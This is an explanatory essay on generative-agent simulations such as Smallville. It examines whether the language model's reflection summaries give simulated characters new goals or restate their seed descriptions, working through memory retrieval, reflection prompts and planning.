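# Whether Reflection Summaries in Generative Agents Create New Goals or Restate Old Ones

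## What reflections are and what would count as a new goal

Generative agents are simulated characters controlled by a large language model. A designer writes a short description of the character, and the model generates what the character does, plans and says. A surrounding program records all of this and feeds parts of the record back to the model. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), a study from Stanford University and Google, introduced the term and remains the usual starting point for work on such characters.

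The simulation placed 25 agents in Smallville, a small town drawn in the style of the video game The Sims, with a cafe, a bar, a park, a college and a few shops. It covered two days of game time, took several days of real time to run and cost thousands of dollars. The language model was gpt-3.5-turbo, then a version of ChatGPT and far weaker than current models. In an ordinary game, programmers script what background characters do. Here, according to Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), written for a general audience, each character got a short biography with a name, job, family, interests and a few habits, and the model generated its behavior from there.

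That biography, called the seed description, is one paragraph long. John Lin's describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people and is "always looking for ways to make the process of getting medication easier". It says that his wife, Mei, is a professor and his son, Eddy, studies music theory. It also lists the neighbours he knows and says he likes discussing local politics with his colleague Tom Moreno. The program splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each phrase as one of John's first memories. Most of these phrases are plain facts, but the one about medication is already something like an aim. The researchers initially gave Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the cafe, the more definite aim of holding a Valentine's Day party there from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February.

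From then on, each agent's record grows. Park and colleagues call this record the memory stream, a time-stamped list of everything the agent has perceived, concluded and planned. An observation records an event the agent perceived, including its own actions. Examples are Isabella setting out the pastries and the refrigerator being empty. A reflection is a more general conclusion that the language model draws from earlier records a few times a day, and the program stores it as another memory. The best-known example is that Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, is dedicated to his research on gentrification. A plan is a sequence of future actions, each with a place, a starting time and a duration, such as reading and taking notes for a paper at a dormitory desk for three hours from 9 a.m. Plans also go into the memory stream, so the model can draw on observations, reflections and earlier plans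 together when it decides what an agent does next.

### Goals defined by their role in planning

Park and colleagues warn against taking human-like descriptions of their agents at face value, which would include the natural description of Isabella as wanting a party. They explain in a footnote that phrases about agents acting or going somewhere are shorthand for readability. They compare the agents to animated Disney characters, whose behaviour is meant to be believable, and add that the behaviours "do not imply genuine agency".

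In one sense, a goal is an outcome that the agent's plans serve to bring about, or an activity that they serve to continue. A sceptic could argue from the footnote that without agency there are no goals, and so no new ones, but goals in this sense don't require agency. Whether an agent has one depends on what certain pieces of text do inside a program, which anyone with the logs can check.

Isabella's party is the clearest case. She invites friends and customers as she meets them, gets her friend Maria to help, and spends the afternoon of the 13th decorating the cafe. By the end of the simulation twelve other agents have heard about the party, and five of them turn up. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, use this example to argue that the program gives an agent's stored sentences their functional roles, because it fixes how the language model processes those sentences on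 the way to an action. The party intention went into planning along with a summary of important events, and a long string of coordinated behaviour came out. Take the party away, they point out, and little is left to unify Isabella's conversations that day. (They also have her inviting every resident of Smallville, which is too generous. The original count is twelve.)

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini draw stronger conclusions from the example. They use a standard philosophical account, taken from Robert Stalnaker, on which a person desires something if they tend to act in ways that would bring it about if their beliefs were true. Isabella's behaviour fits this account, so she counts as having a desire, and they go on to argue that agents like her may have wellbeing. Both conclusions are contested, but the question about reflections depends on neither. Even if Isabella has no desires, we can ask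 which sentence in the file her actions that day depend on.

The definition is also stricter than the everyday sense of wanting something. *Large Language Models as Theory of Mind Aware Generative Agents* (2025), a later paper on such characters, includes a prompt that defines desires as objectives or situations the agent would like to bring about, and intentions as desires the agent has to some extent committed to. A goal in the planning sense is closer to an intention. If John Lin's record includes a longing to see Venice, but none of his plans ever bring him closer to going, then seeing Venice is not one of his goals.

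### The question and its two halves

Park and colleagues leave open whether a reflection ever gives an agent a goal that its seed description and recorded history did not already contain. They describe the seed memories as starting points and expect an agent's behaviour, and the summary of who it is, to evolve as records accumulate. An agent could evolve this way by acquiring detail and habits around its original aims, or by acquiring different ones.

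Philosophers have long disagreed about a related question about people. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, describe two camps. Internalists hold that a person's reasons for action must rest on motivations the person already has, so practical reasoning works out the implications of existing commitments. Externalists hold that reflecting on the features of a situation can produce motivations that do not depend on the old ones. Experiments on simulated characters will not settle this dispute, because it is about what people have reason to do. There is also no complete record of a person's prior motivations to compare a new one with. The question about generative agents is more modest and much easier to check, because an agent's seed description and memory stream are text files that researchers can compare with a new goal.

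Whether a reflection's content is new is a separate question from whether the reflection changes what the agent does, though the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose that on the first evening the model writes that John Lin cares about helping his customers. His seed paragraph already says this almost word for word, but the sentence is now a new record, and if the program includes it in the model's prompt the next morning, John may open the pharmacy half an hour early. Now suppose the model instead writes that John wants to learn to sail, though no one in Smallville has ever mentioned sailing. This content is new, but if no later prompt includes the sentence, it won't affect what John does.

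Something like the second case appeared in Smallville, though in interviews rather than reflections. Seven of the agents who had heard about Isabella's party did not attend. When asked why, three cited conflicts, while the other four said they were interested in going but had not planned to go that day.

Comparing a reflection with the seed description and the earlier records gives evidence about whether its content is new, but cannot show that the reflection affected the agent's plans. Testing that requires running the agent with and without the reflection and comparing the resulting plans.

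### Six kinds of content

The word "new" is too coarse to describe what a reflection may contain, so the table lists six possibilities, ordered roughly by their distance from the seed description. The reflections in the table are all invented and are about John Lin.

| Kind | How it relates to what the agent already had | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Repeats the seed description | "John Lin likes helping people." |
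| Generalisation | Gives a pattern across recorded events that no single record gives | "John Lin is most patient with his elderly customers," after several long conversations at the counter |
| Sub-goal | Adds a goal as a means to one the agent already has | "John Lin wants a second phone line so that customers can order ahead." |
| Specification | Makes a vague goal definite | "For John Lin, easier medication means that nobody waits more than ten minutes." |
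| Adopted goal | Adds a goal that is absent from the seed description but traceable to a recorded event or another agent's words | "John Lin wants to start a book club," after his neighbour Yuriko suggested one |
| New goal | Adds a goal traceable to neither the seed description nor any recorded event | "John Lin wants to learn to sail," with no boat or sailor anywhere in the record |

Some reflections will not fit neatly in one row. Generalisation needs the most care, because it is easy to go from describing a pattern in what someone does to claiming what they care about. Park and colleagues explain the purpose of reflection with an example of this step, in which the model reads memories of Klaus spending hours on a research project and should conclude that he is passionate about research. A deadline and a strict professor could also explain those hours, so the model is adding a motive that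 the records don't contain, and a planner can act on that motive. But Klaus was already doing the research. If the reflection keeps him at it, it has given him a reason for an existing activity rather than a new activity.

Agents in Smallville often adopt goals given to them, and they can do so without reflection. A user can address an agent as its "inner voice", which makes the agent more likely to treat a statement as a directive. When a user, as John's inner voice, told him that he was going to run against Sam Moore in the local election, John decided to run and told his wife and son. Nothing in his seed description has him seeking office. The goal was new to John, but it came from the user, so a reflection written that evening about his political ambitions would only restate it.

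Specification is the hardest of the six to classify. Aims are often too vague to act on. In their encyclopedia entry, Wallace and Kiesewetter observe that people want to succeed in their careers and be loyal to their friends without being clear what either requires, and have to settle that before they can start choosing means. They credit the point to Aurel Kolnai, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, illustrates it with Aramis, a guided transport system on which French government bodies and their main contractor spent around half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. The passenger was to sit down, punch in a destination and arrive without changes or stops. That description is appealing but doesn't settle what to build, and until someone decides, no supplier can bid on a part.

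Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, uses a distinction from Aristotle to separate specifying an end from finding a means to it. Some things serve an end by causing it, as a cloak keeps off the cold. Others are constituents of the end, so their existence already counts as realising it, in part or in full. John's second phone line is a means, like the cloak, because medication is no easier to get if nobody ever rings it. A queue that never lasts more than ten minutes is a constituent, because it is part of what "easier" amounts to. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, likewise treats specification as a relation between two ends, distinct both from deducing a conclusion from a rule and from reasoning about means.

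A specified goal could reasonably be called new. John's seed description doesn't say whether easier medication means shorter queues, home delivery or plainer labels, so whichever one the model picks adds something to the description and changes John's working days. The goal could also be called old, because John would still be pursuing the same thing in one of the forms it could always have taken. It seems best to count a specification as new content serving an old goal and to give it a separate row, since a study that counts specifications as new goals, like sailing, will report far more new goals than one that groups them with the phone line.

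Some specifications are more faithful to the original goal than others. Richardson's doctoral dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), argues that a person can avoid specifying an end arbitrarily by choosing the specification that gives the best fit among all their ends. This test also works fairly well for simulated characters. A reflection that turned "help people" into keeping the pharmacy open until midnight every night would be definite enough, but it would fit poorly with John's love for his family.

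### New compared with what

Whether a goal counts as new also depends on the baseline. One could compare it with the seed description alone, with the seed description and the recorded events, or with both of those and whatever the language model learned in training.

John's book club is a new goal if we compare it only with the seed paragraph, but not if we also include Yuriko's suggestion. A study that compares reflections only with the seed description will therefore credit reflection with goals that came from other agents or users.

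The third baseline needs more care. Park and colleagues build their system on the observation that language models encode a wide range of human behaviour from their training data, and that material can show up in the characters. When asked about her neighbour Adam Smith, Yuriko described him as an economist who had written *Wealth of Nations*. No one in Smallville had told her this; it came from the model's training data about the eighteenth-century author of the same name. The model embellished a fact here, but it could add goals in the same way. Suppose a reflection says that John wants to give a public talk on flu vaccination, though his records mention neither vaccines nor talks. That is a new goal by the second baseline, but it is also what one might expect of a fictional pharmacist.

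Taken broadly, the third baseline would rule out any new goal, because everything the model writes draws on its training. A more useful, narrower version would be to give the model John's seed paragraph with no history, ask it many times what he is likely to want, and count how often the vaccination talk comes up. If it comes up constantly, the reflection has filled in a stereotype. Sailing would presumably come up less often. This test measures how surprising a goal is, not whether it was already written down. The table's definition of a new goal uses the second baseline.

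A weakness of that choice is that recorded events include the agent's own actions, which the language model also wrote. Suppose the model puts a morning run in John's first plan, though nothing in his seed description suggests one. John runs, the program records the run as an observation, and the same thing happens the next day. A reflection that John is committed to keeping fit would then pass as a generalisation from the record, even though the model introduced the interest in fitness in the first plan. Reflections could therefore score zero for new goals while the model kept adding new goals through the plans. Detecting this requires tracing a goal back to the first record in which it appears and checking what input the model had when it wrote that record.

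## How a reflection is made from memories

Park and colleagues publish the prompts and the retrieval formula behind their agents' reflections, so readers can reconstruct most of the input the model received when it wrote one. Once enough has happened to an agent, the program has the model generate three questions about recent records. The program then retrieves memories relevant to each question, and the model writes conclusions that cite those memories.

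### When an agent reflects

When the program creates a memory, it prompts the model to give it an importance score from 1 to 10 for poignancy. The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up or a college acceptance as examples of a 10. Cleaning up the room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. When the scores of the latest events an agent has perceived add up to more than 150, the program starts a round of reflection. In Smallville, that happened roughly two or three times a day.

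An agent needs 76 events rated 2 to pass the threshold but only 19 rated 8, so it reflects more often during a day of break-ups than during a day of housework. The scale doesn't measure whether an event matters to the agent's goals. The prompt that Park and colleagues print contains the scale and the memory, but not who the agent is. The model therefore rates "buying groceries" the same way for an agent supplying a party and an agent who has run out of milk.

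*Reimagining Generative Agents* (Jeong, 2024), a master's dissertation at the University of Edinburgh, rebuilt the architecture in a three-dimensional world and printed a few memories of Alice Wilson, a high-school student whose seed description makes her passionate about coding. Each memory is scored from 0 to 1. An idle office chair got 0.1, preparing a summary of coding project ideas got 0.6, and a record that Alice had changed her plans to work on coding projects got 0.2. Three records are weak evidence, but the change of plan is the closest of them to a decision about what to pursue, and its score did very little to trigger a reflection.

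### Three questions from a hundred records

Once a round starts, the program gives the model the agent's 100 most recent records and asks it for the three most salient "high-level questions we can answer about the subjects in the statements". Klaus Mueller's records included reading a book on gentrification, talking to a librarian about his research project, and a desk at the library being unoccupied. The resulting questions included what topic Klaus is passionate about and what his relationship with Maria Lopez is.

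The program always supplies the model with the latest 100 records, however long it has been since the last round. If events score 5 on average, a round starts after about 30 of them, so the model reads many of the same records in three successive rounds and may well ask similar questions each time. If every event scores 1, a round needs 151 events, and the oldest 51 are not among the records the model reads when it picks its questions. The program can still retrieve those 51 when it searches for answers, but they don't influence what it searches for.

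The choice of question matters because a question can contain an assumption. "What topic is Klaus Mueller passionate about?" assumes that he is passionate about one. If the model had instead generated a question about what Klaus has to hand in this week, it could have used the same records as evidence of a deadline.

### Which memories each question retrieves

The program then searches the whole memory stream with each question. Park and colleagues explain why they search the stream rather than summarise it. When they summarised all of Isabella's experiences and asked what she was passionate about, she talked about collaborations and keeping the cafe clean. When the program retrieved only relevant memories, she talked about making people feel welcome and about the Valentine's Day party.

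Every memory gets a score with three components:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. Importance is the 1-to-10 rating. For relevance, the program has a language model turn each text into a vector, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. It then takes the cosine of the angle between the memory's vector and the question's vector. The three components have different ranges, so the program rescales each to run from 0 to 1:

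scaled value = (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

All three weights, the alphas, are set to 1. The top-ranked memories go into the next prompt, as many as fit.

Suppose the question is what topic Klaus is passionate about, his stream holds only three memories, and the prompt has room for one. The numbers in the table are invented. Each cell gives the raw value, then the scaled one.

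| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus is reading a book on gentrification | 20 hours: 0.905 → 0.00 | 4 → 0.43 | 0.86 → 1.00 | 1.43 |
| Maria invites Klaus to the Valentine's Day party | 6 hours: 0.970 → 0.73 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.74 → 0.25 | 1.98 |
| A library desk is unoccupied | 1 hour: 0.995 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.70 → 0.00 | 1.00 |

The invitation scores higher, although the book answers the question better. With equal weights, a fairly recent and very poignant memory can outscore one that is only relevant. Doubling the weight on relevance would reverse the order, with 2.43 for the book and 2.23 for the invitation. A real stream holds hundreds of memories and a prompt has room for many of them, so the book would probably be included too. But the prompt used to infer what Klaus cares about would still contain the party invitation.

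The example also shows how much rescaling widens differences in recency. With a decay factor of 0.995, a memory that the program had not retrieved for the whole two-day run would still have a raw recency of 0.79. But rescaling always gives the stalest memory 0 and the freshest 1, even if they are only 19 hours apart, as they are here.

Retrieving a memory also makes it count as new in the next search, so Maria's invitation, once retrieved, is more likely to be retrieved again. The same can happen to dull memories. In Jeong's printout, the program created the memory of the idle chair on the morning of 11 May and last retrieved it on the evening of 13 May. A theme that appears in one reflection is therefore more likely to appear in the next, even if the agent has done nothing more about it.

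The formula works as intended in the one real search that Park and colleagues illustrate. For the question of what Isabella is most looking forward to, it gave high ranks to entries about ordering decorations and researching ideas for the party, in a memory stream that also held entries such as the refrigerator being idle. The party was a goal in her memory from the start, so the search retrieved an existing goal.

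### From retrieved memories to insights

The program numbers the retrieved memories and asks the model a final question: "What 5 high-level insights can you infer from the above statements?" The prompt includes a format in which each insight ends with the numbers of the statements that support it. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, for which the model cited statements 1, 2, 8 and 15. The program stores each insight with pointers to the memories the model cited.

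If the program runs this prompt once for each of the three questions, a round yields up to fifteen reflections, or thirty to forty-five a day. LangChain, an open-source toolkit for building applications on language models, includes its own version of the architecture that loops over the questions in this way. With so many conclusions drawn from one day in a small town, many are bound to overlap.

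The insight prompt has no separate place for the agent's seed description. Klaus's seed phrases can still appear in the prompt, because they are among his memories and a search may return them. The model can then easily restate one. A simple test for restatement would be to look for reflections whose pointers all lead back to seed memories.

*Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes a memory system that separates evidence from the summaries and opinions built on it. Its reflection step combines retrieved memories with a profile of the agent's name, background and disposition, so that the profile shapes the opinions the agent forms. Reflections in this system echo the persona by design, whereas in Smallville the echo depends on which memories the search returns.

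The numbered statements can also include plans. In *Architecting Generative Agents*, a Stanford lecture, Park (2024) notes that the memories retrieved for reflection can include earlier reflections and plans. One sample plan in the lecture is to decorate the cafe later in the afternoon, and one sample reflection is that Isabella enjoys organising events and making people feel welcome. If the model drew that reflection from that plan, the evidence for the reflection would be something Isabella had not yet done.

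*The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (2023) treats the whole procedure as summarisation. It calls the choice of three questions "extreme summarization", since the model condenses 100 records into three topics, and the writing of insights "citation-based summarization". This fits the view that reflections restate what the agent already had. It describes the question step well but the insight step less well, because the model was instructed to infer insights from the statements. A summary of Klaus's day would report that he spent it reading and writing about gentrification, while calling him "dedicated" is an inference.

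### Klaus's dedication to research

Because new reflections can cite old ones, they form what Park and colleagues call reflection trees, with observations as the leaves and increasingly abstract conclusions above them. To motivate the idea, they ask Klaus which one person he would choose to spend an hour with. With only observations, he picks Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he runs into most often but only meets in passing. With reflections, he picks Maria. The model infers Klaus's passion for research from the hours he spends on his project, and Maria's interest in research, in a different field, from her own efforts. It then concludes that the two share an interest, which appears in no observation of either student.

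The best-known tree ends with Klaus's idea of himself as highly dedicated to his research. The records quoted in the prompts show how the wording can change on the way up:

1. Observations have Klaus writing a research paper, reading a book on gentrification and talking to a librarian about his project.
2. A reflection has him enjoying the book on gentrification.
3. A further reflection, which cites the one about the book, has him dedicated to his research on gentrification.
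4. At the top, he is highly dedicated to his research.

The most important change comes early, when "is reading", which describes what Klaus does, becomes "enjoys reading", which attributes a motive to him. Park and colleagues point out that the sentence about enjoyment is one of Klaus's earlier reflections, not an observation, but it appears in the next prompt as statement 2, in the same list and style as the observations. When the model generates the conclusion that Klaus is dedicated, part of its evidence is therefore a motive that it supplied itself. The claim then becomes stronger with the addition of "highly" and less specific with the removal of gentrification.

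Park and colleagues print John Lin's seed description in full but not Klaus's, so we can't check directly how much of this conclusion Klaus's description already contained. The nearest substitute is the introduction Klaus gave in an interview at the end of the two days. He said he was 20, studied sociology at Oak Hill College, and was passionate about social justice and exploring different perspectives. He also said he was researching the effects of gentrification in low-income communities for a paper. The table compares the conclusion with that introduction and with the observations.

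| Part of the conclusion | In Klaus's introduction | In the observations |
|---|---|---|
| He does research | Yes, for a paper | Yes, he writes the paper and discusses it with a librarian |
| The research is on gentrification | Yes | Yes, he reads a book on it |
| He is dedicated to it | Partly. He is passionate about social justice, a neighbouring subject | Partly. He puts in the hours, but no record gives his reason |
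| He is highly dedicated | No | No |

The introduction is an imperfect stand-in for Klaus's original description, because the model wrote it after two days of reflections that could have influenced it. His age, degree course and paper topic look like details a designer would write at the start. His passion for social justice probably was in the original too, since John's and Eddy's descriptions have similar phrases about what they love. If so, the reflection generalised about an activity Klaus had from the beginning, his work on the paper, and added a motive drawn from a related interest.

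Klaus's tree is a single favourable example, so it can't show what reflections are usually like. Park and colleagues chose it to explain the method, and Klaus is about the easiest case because he spends most of his day on one project. A tree for John Lin, who divides his time between a pharmacy, a family and local politics, would be a harder test.

### What the prompts request

A model that follows both prompts closely will describe the agent and the people around it. It has to write questions that the records can answer, "given only the information above", and then infer insights from the statements. Neither prompt mentions what the agent should do, wants to do or might try next. Some reflections won't concern the agent's own character, since "the subjects in the statements" includes anyone the agent has met.

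This makes new goals less likely but doesn't rule them out, because a description can contain a goal. "Klaus wants to become a professor" is grammatically a description, just like "Klaus is reading", and the model could give it when asked what he is passionate about. The model may also go beyond the information it is given, as Yuriko's remark about *Wealth of Nations* suggests.

Small changes to the format can also move a reflection closer to planning. In *CityReal* (2026), a recent simulation of city life with large numbers of agents, the model reflects once at the end of each simulated day. It reads a summary of the agent's movements, up to 24 memories from that day and the eight most relevant earlier reflections. It then writes up to four candidate reflections, each with fixed parts: a tendency in the agent's behaviour, the context in which it applies, the supporting evidence, and an implication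 for future behaviour. The 2023 prompts have no equivalent of the last part. For Klaus, the model would have to add something like "so he will probably go to the library on Saturday". This is still a prediction, but a planner could easily treat it as an instruction. Prompts that ask for goals outright go further.

### What the evidence pointers can check

The pointers let anyone with the logs trace a reflection back to its sources. For "dedicated to his research", a reader can look up the four cited records, see when the program created each one and whether it is an observation, a plan or a reflection, and then follow the pointers of any reflection among them down to the leaves. If a goal appears in a reflection but in none of the records beneath it, that reflection introduced the goal.

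A reflection can be reliably traced to the memories behind it only if the program saves the links, and not every version does. In LangChain's code, a comment marks parsing the connections between memories and insights as still to be done, and the program adds each insight to memory as plain text. Anyone studying agents built on that code would have to guess from the wording which memories led to a reflection.

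A link from a reflection to a record shows only that the model cited the record, not that the record supports the reflection. Klaus's reflection is a fair test of that support, since two of its four cited statements are published. Statement 1, that he is writing a research paper, supports the claim that he does research but not that he is dedicated to it. Statement 2, that he enjoys the book on gentrification, comes closer to showing dedication, but it is itself the earlier reflection. The model left out statement 3, a chat with Ayesha Khan about exercising, so it was at least selecting relevant records.

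A reflection can cite real records that do not support it. Suppose the model writes that John Lin wants to open a second pharmacy, and cites statements 2 and 7. In statement 2 he helps a customer find her prescription, and in statement 7 he restocks a shelf. Both concern his work, but neither is evidence that he wants another shop. This reflection would pass a check that the cited records exist, and a study that counted every reflection with citations as a generalisation would miss the new goal.

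The format that Park and colleagues supply adds to the doubt, because it puts the insight first and the record numbers after it in brackets. A language model writes from left to right, so it has already written the conclusion when it picks the evidence. The records were in the prompt and may well have influenced the conclusion, but the list of numbers is a justification produced afterwards and need not match the records that had that influence. A better test would be to delete the cited records, run the prompt again several times, and see whether the conclusion still appears. If "dedicated to his research" still appeared without statements 1, 2, 8 and 15, the model was relying on something else.

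The search for evidence is also biased, because the program looks for memories that resemble the question. A question about Klaus's passion is more likely to retrieve his hours in the library than an afternoon when he avoided working on his paper. The reflection's pointers lead only to memories that the search retrieved.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of how such systems store and use memories, calls the same practice "reflection grounding". Its example is an agent that uses software services and decides that one of them is unreliable. Requiring the agent to cite three concrete failures makes a baseless conclusion less likely. Du grants that the cited evidence may be unrepresentative, and sees the main benefit as a trail that human operators can review. Smallville's pointers seem valuable mainly for the same reason, although the 2023 prompt is looser than the survey's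 example. It sets no minimum number of citations and lets an agent cite earlier reflections as well as events.

Newer designs filter reflections before storing them. *CityReal* compares each candidate with the reflections the agent already has. If the candidate is consistent with an existing reflection, the program merges the two and adds the new evidence to the old entry. It creates up to three new entries a day for candidates that capture a distinct recurring pattern, but none for those with limited evidence. The filter should remove many unfounded conclusions, including most goals that have no basis in the agent's memories. It would probably also remove some goals that do have one. For example, if Yuriko suggested a book club to John once, and the model wrote that evening that he wanted to start one, the reflection would be accurate but supported by only one conversation.

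## How reflections steer plans, and whether that makes them goals

A stored reflection, such as the one about Klaus Mueller's dedication to his research, can affect his decisions in two ways. The program may retrieve it when he has to decide something, or the model may use it when writing the short summary of Klaus that appears at the top of many of his prompts, including the one that plans his day.

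### Retrieval in the moment

At every time step, the program prompts the model to choose whether an agent continues its plan or reacts to what it has just perceived. Park and colleagues give the example of John Lin, who comes home early and sees his son, Eddy, taking a short walk. The program searches John's memory with two queries, one about his relationship with Eddy and one about what Eddy is doing. The model summarizes the results in a few lines: Eddy is John's son, has been working on a composition for his class, and likes to walk around the garden when thinking about music. The model then suggests asking Eddy about the composition, and the program rewrites John's plan from that moment on.

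The line about Eddy's walks describes a habit, so it may well have begun as a reflection, though Park and colleagues don't label it as one. It probably led John to see that his son was composing as he walked. But John's interest in Eddy was already in his seed description, which mentions how much he loves his family, and knowing about the habit gave him an occasion to act on that interest.

This influence is inconsistent because the queries depend on what the agent perceives. A reflection about Klaus's dedication to research will probably be retrieved when he runs into a librarian, but not when his breakfast is burning.

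Later designs have changed this step. *Affordable Generative Agents* (2024) describes the original system as putting relevant events directly into the planning prompt. Its version keeps a running summary for each agent and compresses newly retrieved events into it. When two agents talk, that summary goes into the prompt under a heading for the speaker's thoughts. A reflection compressed this way could keep influencing an agent long after it stops being a separate sentence, which would make it much harder to trace a goal to its source.

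### The summary at the top of the prompt

The summary gives a reflection much wider reach. The program builds it in three steps:

1. It searches the memory stream with three queries: the agent's core characteristics, the agent's current daily occupation, and the agent's feeling about his recent progress in life.
2. For each query, the model condenses the retrieved records into a sentence or two.
3. The program joins the three answers to the agent's name, age and traits, and keeps the result for use in later prompts. It rebuilds the summary at regular intervals.

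Park and colleagues describe the result as a summary of the agent's "overall goals and disposition", although none of the three queries mentions goals. The summary appears at the top of the prompts for planning the day, reacting, conversing and choosing where to go, so one sentence in it can affect dozens of decisions.

Reflections have a good chance of getting into the agent's summary because the search favours records that are close in meaning to the query. "Klaus is dedicated to his research" is much closer to a query about core characteristics than "Klaus is reading a book" is. Seed phrases have the same advantage, since designers write them in the same style, so the original persona and later reflections can displace each other from the summary's few lines. The model can drop a reflection when it condenses the records, and a reflection written just after the program rebuilds the summary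 won't appear until the next rebuild.

It is unknown how often reflections are among the records used to summarize an agent's core characteristics. Park and colleagues print only two of the records used for Eddy, that he studies music theory and composition and that he is working on a new piece, and neither looks like a reflection.

"Generative Agents: Interactive Simulacra of Human Behavior" prints almost all of the prompt for Eddy's day. The prompt opens with his name, his age (19) and three traits: friendly, outgoing and hospitable. It then describes his studies, his love of exploring musical styles and his composition project for college. The last sentence of the summary, which judging by its position answers the query about recent progress, describes Eddy as excited about the new composition but adds that he "wants to dedicate more hours in the day" to it. An outline of his Tuesday follows,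 and the prompt then breaks off at the first item of Wednesday's plan for the model to continue.

In the model's plan, Eddy went to classes at 10 a.m. and worked on the composition from 1 to 5 p.m. The model later divided that afternoon into hours, then into stretches of five to fifteen minutes, including a light snack at 4:00 and a short walk at 4:05.

Eddy's case is the closest the published material comes to showing a self-assessment become a plan. A query about his feelings returned a wish, which went into the planning prompt, and the resulting plan set aside four hours for his composition. The composition was already a class assignment, which Eddy had told his father was due that week. The last sentence of the summary added that he wanted to spend more time on it.

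It's hard to know whether Eddy would have spent those four hours composing anyway. The same prompt mentions the project two sentences earlier, and the outline of Tuesday may have included an afternoon at his desk. That outline carries habits from one day to the next without reflection. Running the prompt twenty times without the sentence about more hours would give a reasonable answer for Eddy.

Agreement between a reflection and a plan is weak evidence that one shaped the other, because both can come from the same memories. In Park's lecture, Isabella's plan to decorate the cafe and her reflection about enjoying organising events appear beside three memories of her preparing for the party. The party could explain both, and she would probably have decorated the cafe without the reflection.

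In some versions of the architecture, reflections never enter the summary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook for a graduate course, includes an exercise based on Smallville in which every prompt contains a fixed description of the agent's traits, occupation, relationships and goals, along with retrieved memories that change from prompt to prompt. A reflection in that version appears in a prompt only if it is retrieved, while the goals that the designer wrote are always there.

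### Maria instead of Wolfgang

Park and colleagues demonstrate that reflection changes a decision by having Klaus choose someone to spend an hour with. He picks his dormitory neighbour Wolfgang at first, but picks Maria once he has reflections to draw on.

The reflections change Klaus's choice but not the interest behind it. He was already spending hours on his research, and the reflections add that Maria shares something he cares about. Similarly, a man who loves chess and discovers that his neighbour plays has a new reason to knock on her door, but that reason comes from his existing love of chess.

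Klaus's preference for Maria is new, but it derives from his interest in research. Someone who thinks reflections create goals could point out that no earlier record has him wanting her company. But if he lost interest in research, he would also lose this reason for choosing her. Of the six kinds of content, a plan to see her would be a sub-goal if she could help with his paper, or a specification if talking to a fellow researcher is part of what he enjoys about research. An internalist would recognise this pattern, since Klaus has worked out an implication of a motivation he already had.

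The example also doesn't show Klaus making a plan. The user supplied the idea of spending an hour with someone, and Klaus only had to name a person. He later went to the Valentine's Day party with Maria, but she invited him, and the designers had written her crush on Klaus into her description.

In the printed interview from the end of the two days, Klaus was asked a slightly different question, about someone he had talked to recently, and gave a different answer, Ayesha Khan, a student writing her thesis on Shakespeare's language. He chose her because they had talked about their research projects and shared ideas for improving them. In this interview, Wolfgang is also no longer someone Klaus only sees in passing. He has discussed the research paper with Klaus several times, given him useful resources and invited him to lunch. The person Klaus picks varies with the question and the history,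 but his interest in research stays the same.

### The loop from plans back to reflections

A reflection can also strengthen the evidence for itself. If "dedicated to his research" helps put a morning of reading into Klaus's plan, Klaus reads, and the program records the reading as observations. The next round of reflection draws on those observations and may well produce the same conclusion, that Klaus is dedicated to his research. This effect adds to the boost a memory gets from being retrieved.

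An example with invented numbers shows how this could shift an agent's priorities. Klaus is active for 12 hours a day, and the program records one observation every half hour, or 24 a day. On the first day he spends four hours on research. Each evening the program stores eight reflections, all about his research. The next morning it retrieves all 32 records from the day before, and the model gives research the same share of the new day as its share of those records.

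| Day | Hours of research | Research observations, out of 24 | Research share of the 32 records retrieved next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 of 32, or 50% |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 of 32, or 63% |
| 3 | 7.5 | 15 | 23 of 32, or 72% |

By the third day, Klaus spends four and a half hours on everything other than research, down from eight. If the rule kept running, his research time would approach twelve hours a day. His research goal has gained priority, but its content has not changed since the simulation began, and no record contains a goal that he lacked on the first day.

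The growth depends on the assumption that research takes up a larger share of Klaus's reflections than of his day. With no reflections, research would make up 8 of 24 records every morning, and Klaus would keep spending four hours a day on it. The same would happen if a third of the reflections concerned research, because it takes up a third of his day. So the loop amplifies a goal only when reflections over-represent it. That seems likely, because the program asks the model for the most salient questions about an agent, and a research project is more salient than routine activities like lunch.

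In practice, planning has constraints that the example leaves out. Klaus has to eat and sleep, other agents interrupt him, and the model's plans reflect roughly what a student's day looks like. The Smallville simulation was also too short to show the loop at work, because it ran for two game days and the first day's reflections could influence only one new morning plan.

Klaus's interview is suggestive at best. He said that on a typical weekday he goes to the library to work on his paper, takes breaks for lunch and a walk, and often returns until around 6 p.m. At 10 p.m., he said, he would probably be studying for the paper. But Park and colleagues published no matching interview from the first morning, so Klaus may have spent this much time on research from the start.

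The exercise in van Duijn and colleagues is better designed to catch such a shift. Two baristas, Dolores and Maeve, start with matched personalities and work under Bernard, a moody and sometimes confrontational manager. Maeve has the standard memory. For Dolores, the program adds a fourth term to the retrieval score for how emotionally charged a memory is, and multiplies that term by 1.5 if the memory is unpleasant. If a compliment and a criticism both have a charge of 0.8, the compliment's score rises by 0.8 and the criticism's by 1.2. Dolores should therefore recall Bernard's criticism and reflect on it more often than Maeve does.

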